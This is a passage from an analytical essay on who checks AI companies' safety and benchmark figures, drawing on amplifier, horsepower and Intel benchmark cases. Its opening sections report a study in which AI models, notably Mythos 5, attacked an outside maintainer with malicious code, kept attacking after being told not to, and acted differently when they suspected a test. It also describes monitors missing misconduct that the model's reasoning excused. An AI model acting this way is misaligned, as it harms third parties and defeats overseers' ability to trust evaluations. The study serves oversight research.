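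*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) tested whether what happened in July was a fluke by running eight models through 100 broadly similar simulated scenarios. Nothing the models did could reach the real internet. The table gives the share of trials in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the reason models usually gave in their private reasoning when they stopped short.

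| Model | Tried to attack an outsider | Main reason for stopping otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
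| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two models at the bottom, Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5, both had attack rates of zero, but for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or outside its task, whereas GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it wouldn't work. A zero like GPT-5.5's could disappear as models improve. Opus 4.8 also cited obstacles, and Mythos 5, a more capable model, attacked far more often. Neither zero proves that the model would never attack. If Mythos 5.1's 0.3% stands for one case, there were about 300 trials per model, so the true rate for either model is probably below about 1%. That limit would be higher if trials of the same scenario tended to go the same way.

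OpenAI's launch table contained a similar zero for GPT-6 Astra, in a test where GPT-5.6 Sol often went beyond its authorised target. In AISI's scenarios the order was reversed, with Astra attacking in 32% of trials and Sol in 7%. The tests differ in many ways, and Astra's result has a complication, described below. But a buyer could not conclude from OpenAI's test alone that Astra stays within bounds elsewhere.

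Järviniemi and colleagues also replayed the July run up to the moment before the attack, after adding evidence to the model's progress notes that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With enough of this evidence, Mythos 5 said when asked that an attack would harm a real person, but it still attacked when left to continue. Even after they added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 attempts. Other models showed the same gap between what they said and what they did, to a lesser degree.

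This bears on the *Safetywashing* result. A benchmark like ETHICS tests whether a model can tell that an action is wrong, and Mythos 5 often could, but the maintainer cared how often it would take the action anyway. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) had separated tests of moral knowledge from tests of behaviour and warned readers not to rely on the distinction without measuring. The July replays provide a measurement for one type of task.

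### When models recognise a test

A newer Claude model is much less likely to attack in these scenarios. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed to the drop, but AISI can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they suspected a test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its trials, and the later Anthropic models did so much more often.

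How much that could matter is a short calculation. Suppose a model always behaves when it suspects a test, which happens in a share s of trials, and misbehaves at a rate r when it doesn't. The test then records

$$\text{observed rate}=(1-s)\,r$$

For Mythos 5, with s at 2%, the observed 60% is nearly the true rate. For a model that suspects a test 90% of the time, an observed 1% would mean that r is 10%, which is the rate outsiders would see if the model rarely suspected a test in ordinary use. The assumption that a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test is extreme, since it may misbehave anyway, or behave well for reasons unrelated to suspicion. Also, s comes from the model's written reasoning, which may not include everything that influences it.

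In November, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests. The system card, which Mowshowitz quotes, also reported more signs that the newer model knew it was being evaluated. Under the formula, if the observed rate stays at 1% while s rises from 50% to 75%, r doubles from 2% to 4%. Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether this happened, but the same score is weaker evidence of good behaviour when the model is more likely to suspect a test.

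Tests can also overstate the danger, because a model that thinks its surroundings are fake may do things it would not do to a real person. In AISI's scenarios, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of trials that the results it was getting back were fabricated, so its 32% is hard to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues at the institute recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model believes it's in a simulation. In July, Mythos 5 had described the maintainer, who was a real person, as a simulated character.

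Volkswagen's engineers wrote code to detect when a car was being tested on rollers. An AI model could learn to behave differently under test without anyone intending it, because training rewards good conduct in situations that developers set up. That would be harder to prove, since there is no hidden routine for an investigator to find. However, testers can often read a model's reasoning, and the West Virginia engineers who tested a Passat had no equivalent evidence.

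For AI models, the closest equivalent of a road test is monitoring what they do in ordinary use. Companies already use automated monitors to check their models' logs for signs of misconduct, but the July investigation exposed a weakness in these monitors, which may miss misconduct when the model's reasoning excuses it. Mythos 5 gave bad arguments for treating its targets as simulated, and all the clearly invalid arguments that the institute counted favoured continuing the task. Anthropic had an earlier incident with the same model, which its after-the-fact monitor would probably not have flagged because the model's reasoning already contained an excuse.

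## Who corrected the numbers: standards bodies, regulators and courts

AI companies write their own system cards and run most of their own monitors, so they largely decide which safety numbers the public sees. Makers of amplifiers, cars and processors once had similar control over the numbers they advertised. Standards bodies, regulators and courts later limited that control, often after many years, and their remedies differed widely.

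### Amplifier watts

An amplifier's main advertised specification is its power in watts, which largely determines how loudly it can play. The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule Relating to Power Output Claims for Amplifiers* (2024) recounts that the audio industry had failed since the mid-1950s to agree on one useful test. Manufacturers tested in different ways and got different figures for the same product. A buyer had to subtract 10% to 25% from an advertised "music power" rating and halve the result to get a realistic figure, so 100 advertised watts meant about 38 to 45 in normal use.

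An amplifier's measured power depends heavily on three test settings. The first is the load, the electrical resistance of the speaker. An amplifier that delivers 215 watts into 8 ohms, the load most home amplifiers are designed for, might deliver 550 into 2 ohms. The second is the range of pitches, because a cheap amplifier may be powerful at the pitch of a trumpet and weak in the bass. The third is how much distortion is allowed. One amplifier might produce 20 watts at 0.5% distortion and 30 at 5%. If the effects of load and distortion multiplied, a maker could advertise nearly four times as many watts by choosing favorable settings.

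In 1974 the FTC fixed some of the test conditions. For example, testers had to run amplifiers in still air at 77 degrees Fahrenheit or more, so they could not use cooling equipment to reach a power that would overheat the amplifier at home. But the FTC left makers much of the choice over the three settings above, provided they disclosed them. In 2000 it stopped requiring the disclosure in media advertising but still required it in brochures and specification sheets.

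The FTC reviewed the rule in 2020 and received 550 relevant comments, all but one in favour of keeping it. Its staff then found dozens of cases in which sellers advertised the same equipment with very different wattages, and traced the differences to the test settings. The FTC concluded that disclosing the settings was unlikely to prevent deception, because the average buyer doesn't understand them and would need complex calculations to make two claims comparable.

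Since August 2024, the FTC has required amplifier makers that advertise power to measure it into 8 ohms, across the whole range of human hearing, with no more than 1% distortion and noise. They must label the result "FTC Power Output Rating". Any other wattage must appear in smaller type, with a statement outside the footnotes that it was not tested under the FTC standard. OpenAI disclosed the changed settings behind GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% score on ARC-AGI-3 in a footnote, where an amplifier maker could no longer put a comparable disclosure.

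The FTC first proposed a distortion limit of 0.1%. A commenter pointed out that every vacuum-tube amplifier *Stereophile* magazine had reviewed in ten years would fail it. Their makers could not have advertised any power figure, so the FTC raised the limit to 1%.

The Consumer Technology Association (CTA), which represents the manufacturers, objected that some products are not designed for the standard load or the full range of pitches. The FTC replied that the group had named no affected company and supplied no data. CTA later petitioned for clarification or an amendment, and the FTC's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities* (2026) raises the possibility of exempting soundbars and similar devices, because the test may misstate their real output. It also suggests exempting products designed or packaged before the change.

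The objection matters because a uniform test can still be a bad one. The FTC wanted the 1974 rule to reflect "conditions which are encountered in the home". In 1966, it had backed a uniform test for cigarette tar that did not match how people smoked.

### From gross to net horsepower

Until the early 1970s, American carmakers usually advertised gross horsepower, measured on a bare engine with ideal ignition timing and no muffler or alternator. Net horsepower is measured with the engine as installed in the car, including its normal exhaust and accessories. Ate Up With Motor's *Understanding Gross Versus Net Horsepower Ratings* gives the example of Chevrolet's 1955 V8, which made 162 horsepower gross and 137 net.

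The gap widened from the mid-1950s, as carmakers learned that big numbers sold cars, and some gross figures exceeded the installed power by 25% or more. But by the mid-1960s, makers were deliberately understating their most powerful engines. In 1966 Chevrolet enlarged a 425-horsepower engine, briefly advertised it at 450, then went back to 425. Low figures could put a car in an easier drag-racing class, and high ones attracted safety campaigners and insurance surcharges. An AI company could similarly prefer a low score on a test of hacking or biological knowledge if a high one brought extra rules.

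Engineers already had a better test, and net figures had appeared in workshop manuals for years. *ENGINE RATING CODE* (1971), from the Society of Automotive Engineers, set conditions for both "SAE net" and "SAE gross" ratings, but makers could still choose which one to advertise. California removed that choice with a law passed in 1970. For gasoline vehicles under 6,000 pounds, from the 1972 model year on, the state's *Vehicle Code section 9950* requires any advertisement or manual that mentions horsepower to give only the net figure. The big carmakers switched to net figures nationwide instead of publishing one figure for California and another for everyone else.

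Carscoops lists engines for which both figures exist. The Mustang row compares 1971 with 1972 and assumes that Ford did not change the engine.

| Engine | Gross horsepower | Net horsepower | Net as share of gross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cadillac Eldorado V8 | 365 | 235 | 64% |
| Chevrolet Corvette 454 | 365 | 285 | 78% |
| Chevrolet Corvette LT1 | 330 | 275 | 83% |
| Dodge Charger 426 Hemi | 425 | 350 | 82% |
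| Ford Mustang six-cylinder | 145 | 95 | 66% |

Gross ratings exaggerated some engines' power more than others', enough to rank them in the wrong order. The Cadillac and the larger Corvette engine had the same gross rating but differed by 50 horsepower as installed. The Corvette LT1 had a lower gross rating than the Cadillac but was more powerful as installed.

The change also suited the carmakers. It let them signal to politicians that the horsepower race was over, and it hid how much power engines had lost to new emissions equipment and lower compression. Cadillac's engine appeared to lose 41% of its power, falling from 400 horsepower in 1970 to 235 a year or two later, but on the gross measure it had lost only 9%. Changing a test prevents direct comparison with older products, as happened when Artificial Analysis replaced the tests in its index.

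Even net ratings left some room for interpretation. In 2005 SAE added a certification procedure that requires a qualified independent observer at the test. Some engines' ratings then fell and a few rose, mostly without any change to the engines. SAE's *Engine Power Test Code* (2005) makes certification voluntary, but a maker that advertises its rating as certified has to follow the procedure.

### SPEC and a compiler that knew the test

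Computer makers founded SPEC, the nonprofit behind the SPEC CPU tests, in 1988, so the sellers wrote their own rules, which they enforce through a licence. The terms of the 2017 test suite require anyone who publicly discloses a result to follow SPEC's run and reporting rules or clearly label the figure an estimate. SPEC kept this requirement for its 2026 suite. It treats a published result as a declaration of expected performance as well as a record of one run.

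Vendors compile the SPEC programs themselves, and because a good compiler makes programs run faster, the rules allow tuning that would help many programs. In February 2024, SPEC ruled that Intel's compiler had gone beyond this by using "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset" to speed up one program, which converts documents from one format to another. SPEC attached a note to the affected results and stopped publishing new ones that used the optimization. Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks* counts more than 2,600 affected results.

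The same article cites an estimate that the trick raised the overall integer score by 9%. That score is a geometric mean of ten programs, so if one program runs x times as fast and the rest do not change, the overall score rises by a factor of

$$x^{1/10}=1.09,\qquad\text{so}\qquad x=1.09^{10}\approx 2.4$$

A 9% gain in the overall score therefore means that the one program ran about 2.4 times as fast. A buyer who saw only that score would have noticed a modest, believable lead.

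ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* found the effect in published results for two servers, each with two 60-core Intel chips of nearly the same design. The newer server, which had faster chips and a later compiler, scored higher on nine programs but clearly lower on the tenth. Different companies made the servers, so the comparison is not a controlled experiment, but the tenth program is the one that SPEC named.

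SPEC added notes to the old results but did not remove or recalculate them, so a buyer comparing a flagged server with a rival has to guess how much to subtract. Intel had already removed the trick from its compiler when the notes appeared, and ServeTheHome suspects that SPEC discovered the problem long before then.

### The FTC's case against Intel

The FTC had already challenged Intel over its compiler in December 2009. The *Complaint* alleges that Intel redesigned the compiler around 2003, when AMD was launching a strong server chip called Opteron, so that the software it produced ran more slowly on rivals' processors. The software could check which company had made the chip and use certain fast instructions only on Intel's, even if the other chip supported them. Customers and software companies blamed AMD for the slow programs.

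Suppose a program takes 110 seconds on an Intel chip and 100 seconds on an AMD chip when both use their fast instructions, so AMD is 10% faster. Without those instructions, the AMD chip takes 130 seconds. If the compiler turns them off only for AMD, Intel appears 18% faster, even though every timing is accurate.

Several benchmark organisations built their tests with this compiler, and according to the complaint Intel didn't tell them what it had changed. Intel then advertised a 27% lead over an AMD chip on one of these tests, SYSmark 2007, which it said measured real-life activities. It also recommended a related laptop test in a paper meant to help governments write purchasing requirements, so a flawed benchmark could have decided which computers public offices were allowed to buy.

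Intel settled in 2010 without admitting it had broken the law. Under the FTC's *Decision and Order*, it had to tell customers where its compiler favoured Intel chips, and it needed reliable evidence before claiming the compiler was as good as or better than a competitor's. It also had to offer up to $10 million in total to customers who had relied on its statements and wanted to rebuild their software with another compiler. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* calls the order remedial and explains that the agency can't impose fines for antitrust violations.

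The order let Intel keep favouring its own chips as long as it disclosed the practice. Whenever Intel cited a benchmark, it had to warn that the software "may have been optimized for performance only on Intel microprocessors". Because the warning appeared whether or not the test was fair, it could not help readers tell fair tests from unfair ones. The FTC later found that amplifier buyers don't use technical disclosures, so it is doubtful that many people benefited.

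The order lasted ten years and had expired before Intel released the compilers that SPEC ruled against. The 2010 complaint concerned slowing rivals down, whereas the later compilers helped Intel on one test. Even so, the 2010 case does not seem to have settled how far Intel could tune its compiler around a benchmark.

### The Pentium 4 lawsuit

Buyers of the first Pentium 4 computers sued Intel and Hewlett-Packard in March 2004, according to their lawyers' page, Gibbs Mura's *Intel and HP Pentium 4 Class Action Lawsuit*. They alleged that Intel had secretly written benchmark tests to favour the chip, paid software companies to hide its flaws, and disabled features on the older Pentium III to make it look worse.

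The case went through three hearings on whether the buyers could sue as a group, and one appeal. The parties settled in June 2014, the day before the trial was due to start. Intel agreed to pay $15 to each eligible buyer, with no receipt required, and to donate $4 million in money or computer products for education. The $15 payment was less than 2% of the $819 bulk price of the faster of the two Pentium 4 chips at launch.

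Intel and HP admitted no liability and maintained that the two disputed benchmarks, WebMark 2001 and SYSmark 2001, were fair, according to The Register's *FIFTEEN whole dollars on offer for cranky Pentium 4 buyers*. There was no trial, so no court ruled on whether the benchmarks were fair. The suit also did little to clean up later benchmarks. Five years after the suit began, the FTC complained about how Intel used the 2007 version of SYSmark.

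### Accuracy claims for AI products

Regulators have begun to apply ordinary consumer law to the performance figures that AI companies advertise. In April 2025 the FTC announced a case against Workado, which had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, the tool was 53% accurate on general text in independent testing, because Workado had trained it on academic writing.

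Suppose a teacher checks 100 essays, 10 of them written by AI, with a tool that is equally accurate on human and AI writing. At 98% accuracy, the tool flags about 9.8 AI essays and 1.8 human ones, so 84% of its accusations are right. At 53%, it flags about 5.3 AI essays and 42.3 human ones, so only 11% are right, about the same as if the teacher picked essays at random.

The FTC's order, made final that August, bars Workado from making claims about the detector's effectiveness without reliable evidence and required it to notify customers. The order did not include a fine.

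Texas had reached a comparable settlement in September 2024 with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose AI summarises patients' records for hospital staff. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The state's attorney general concluded that the company's figures were probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing, and the settlement included no fine.

A rate that low is very hard to demonstrate. By the same reasoning as for 300 clean trials, Pieces would need about 300,000 summaries without a severe error. Comparing them with patient records at five minutes each would take a clinician 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work. The settlement requires Pieces to explain how it defines and calculates any such metric or to hire an independent auditor. It doesn't define "severe", so a competitor could advertise a rate with the same name and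 a looser definition.

Both companies are small, and each sold one product with one prominent number. A forty-row table with footnotes is harder for a regulator to challenge, because each score may be accurate while the comparison may be misleading.

### How long the corrections took

The table compares the corrections. The delay is roughly the time from when the misleading number came into use to the remedy. For the two AI products, I estimated it from when such products became common.

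| Number | Who corrected it | Delay | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplifier watts | FTC | About 20 years to the first rule, 50 more to close its gaps | One test and one label for every seller |
| Gross horsepower | California legislature | About 17 years | Only the net rating allowed |
| SPEC scores with Intel's compiler trick | SPEC | About 2 years | Notes on old results, none accepted in future |
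| Benchmarks built with Intel's compiler | FTC | About 7 years | Warnings and up to $10 million for customers |
| Pentium 4 benchmark scores | Buyers' lawsuit | About 13 years | $15 per buyer and a $4 million donation |
| Workado's 98% accuracy | FTC | Probably under 3 years | Evidence required for future claims |
| Pieces' hallucination rate | Texas attorney general | Probably under 3 years | Explain the metric or hire an auditor |

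The horsepower law and the 2024 amplifier rule set test conditions for a whole industry. Even carmakers that had never exaggerated had to change their advertisements, and buyers could compare any two new cars. SPEC's ruling also applies to everyone who submits a result, but it covers only one trick. The Pentium 4 settlement paid a few buyers a small amount and did not make later benchmarks any less open to dispute. Each of the other remedies bound one company and changed what it had to disclose or be able to prove.

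Standardizing a test takes time, however. The FTC needed more than three and a half years, from December 2020 to August 2024, to decide three settings for testing amplifiers. That delay was tolerable because a watt doesn't change. AI models saturated the hardest tier of FrontierMath in about 14 months, so a regulator that took as long as the FTC to write a particular set of AI questions into law would be requiring a test that every leading model passes. Rules about attempts, tools and spending would become outdated more slowly than rules that specify the questions.

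These records are also a poor guide to how common misleading numbers are. The dozens of inconsistent amplifier ratings were on no list of violations before FTC staff went looking, and the old rule largely allowed them. Advertising gross horsepower was legal in 1965. The records may also include claims that weren't misleading, because the FTC's case against Intel, the Pentium 4 suit, and the Workado and Pieces cases all ended in settlements. Settlements show what officials or buyers alleged, and a company may settle a weak case to save money.

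### Statements about catastrophic risk

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, forbids the largest AI developers to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

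The law exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. This exemption could be broad. Suppose a company rates a risk as low, then finds that a safeguard had been partly missing for months, as Anthropic did with its filters. If the company had good reason to think the safeguard worked, its rating was wrong but probably lawful. A rating such as "low" is also hard to prove false. METR thought Anthropic's rating was probably right even though it found the supporting argument inadequate.

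The law also covers what a company says about following its own safety framework, which it must publish. This part is easier to enforce, because a prosecutor can more easily compare the framework with the company's records than measure the chance of a catastrophe. As with horsepower, one state's rule could have national effect, because a company that publishes the same system card everywhere has to make it comply with California law.

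Anthropic has also faced scrutiny under US securities law since its shares began trading in November 2026. Investors can sue over false or misleading statements that mattered to their decisions. If the statement was in the formal documents for a share offering, they generally don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Courts usually dismiss a boast such as "the most intelligent model in the world" as sales talk, but a specific benchmark score is easier to sue over.

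In a 2015 case about the pharmacy company Omnicare, the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in an offering document is not false merely because it turns out to be wrong, but it can still mislead investors if the company omits important facts about how it reached the opinion. That rule could apply to an AI company that gives investors a "low" risk rating while withholding serious evidence against it.

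Investors generally must have lost money on their shares to sue under securities law, so the law does little for a user harmed by a model. It also does nothing about a misleading score that doesn't affect the share price. But it gives private lawyers, who are paid from any damages, a reason to check a company's claims, whereas SB 53 depends on one attorney general's office.

### What AI's independent testers can demand

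Outside testers do most of the routine checking of AI companies' numbers. Their funding sources differ, but none of the four best known can compel an AI company to do anything.

| Tester | Main source of money | Usual access |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Grants, plus some commissions from AI companies | Models on sale, sometimes early access |
| Artificial Analysis | Business customers, including AI companies | Models on sale, sometimes early access |
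| METR | Donations | By agreement, sometimes with internal documents |
| UK AI Security Institute | British taxpayers | By agreement, often before release and with safeguards off |

Industry funding is a reason for caution, as OpenAI's undisclosed funding of FrontierMath showed, but a tester that takes it can still be reliable. Computer companies founded SPEC, and SPEC still ruled against Intel. Its members compete with each other, so a trick that helps one hurts the rest, and they had agreed on the rules in advance. An AI tester with one large sponsor lacks the protection that competing members provide.

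Needing access from the company is a bigger problem for checking safety numbers than for checking capability scores. Artificial Analysis can buy access to the same model as any customer, run its tests and publish a result the maker dislikes. An outsider needs the company's permission to learn how a model behaves with its filters off, what its hidden reasoning contains or how many incidents the company's monitors have missed. METR accepts no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but Anthropic still held a veto over METR's October review. A company that expected a worse review could decline to take part, and outsiders might never learn that it had been asked.

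SPEC can refuse to publish a result and hold vendors to its licence. The owner of an AI benchmark could use similar terms to require companies to state the number of attempts and the budget with any score they publish. That would work for capability tests, but a licence can't give outsiders access to a company's internal logs.

The FTC can demand documents when it investigates. The European Union's AI Act goes further for general-purpose models. It allows the European Commission to require access to a model for evaluation, and to fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Those enforcement powers were due to start in August 2026.
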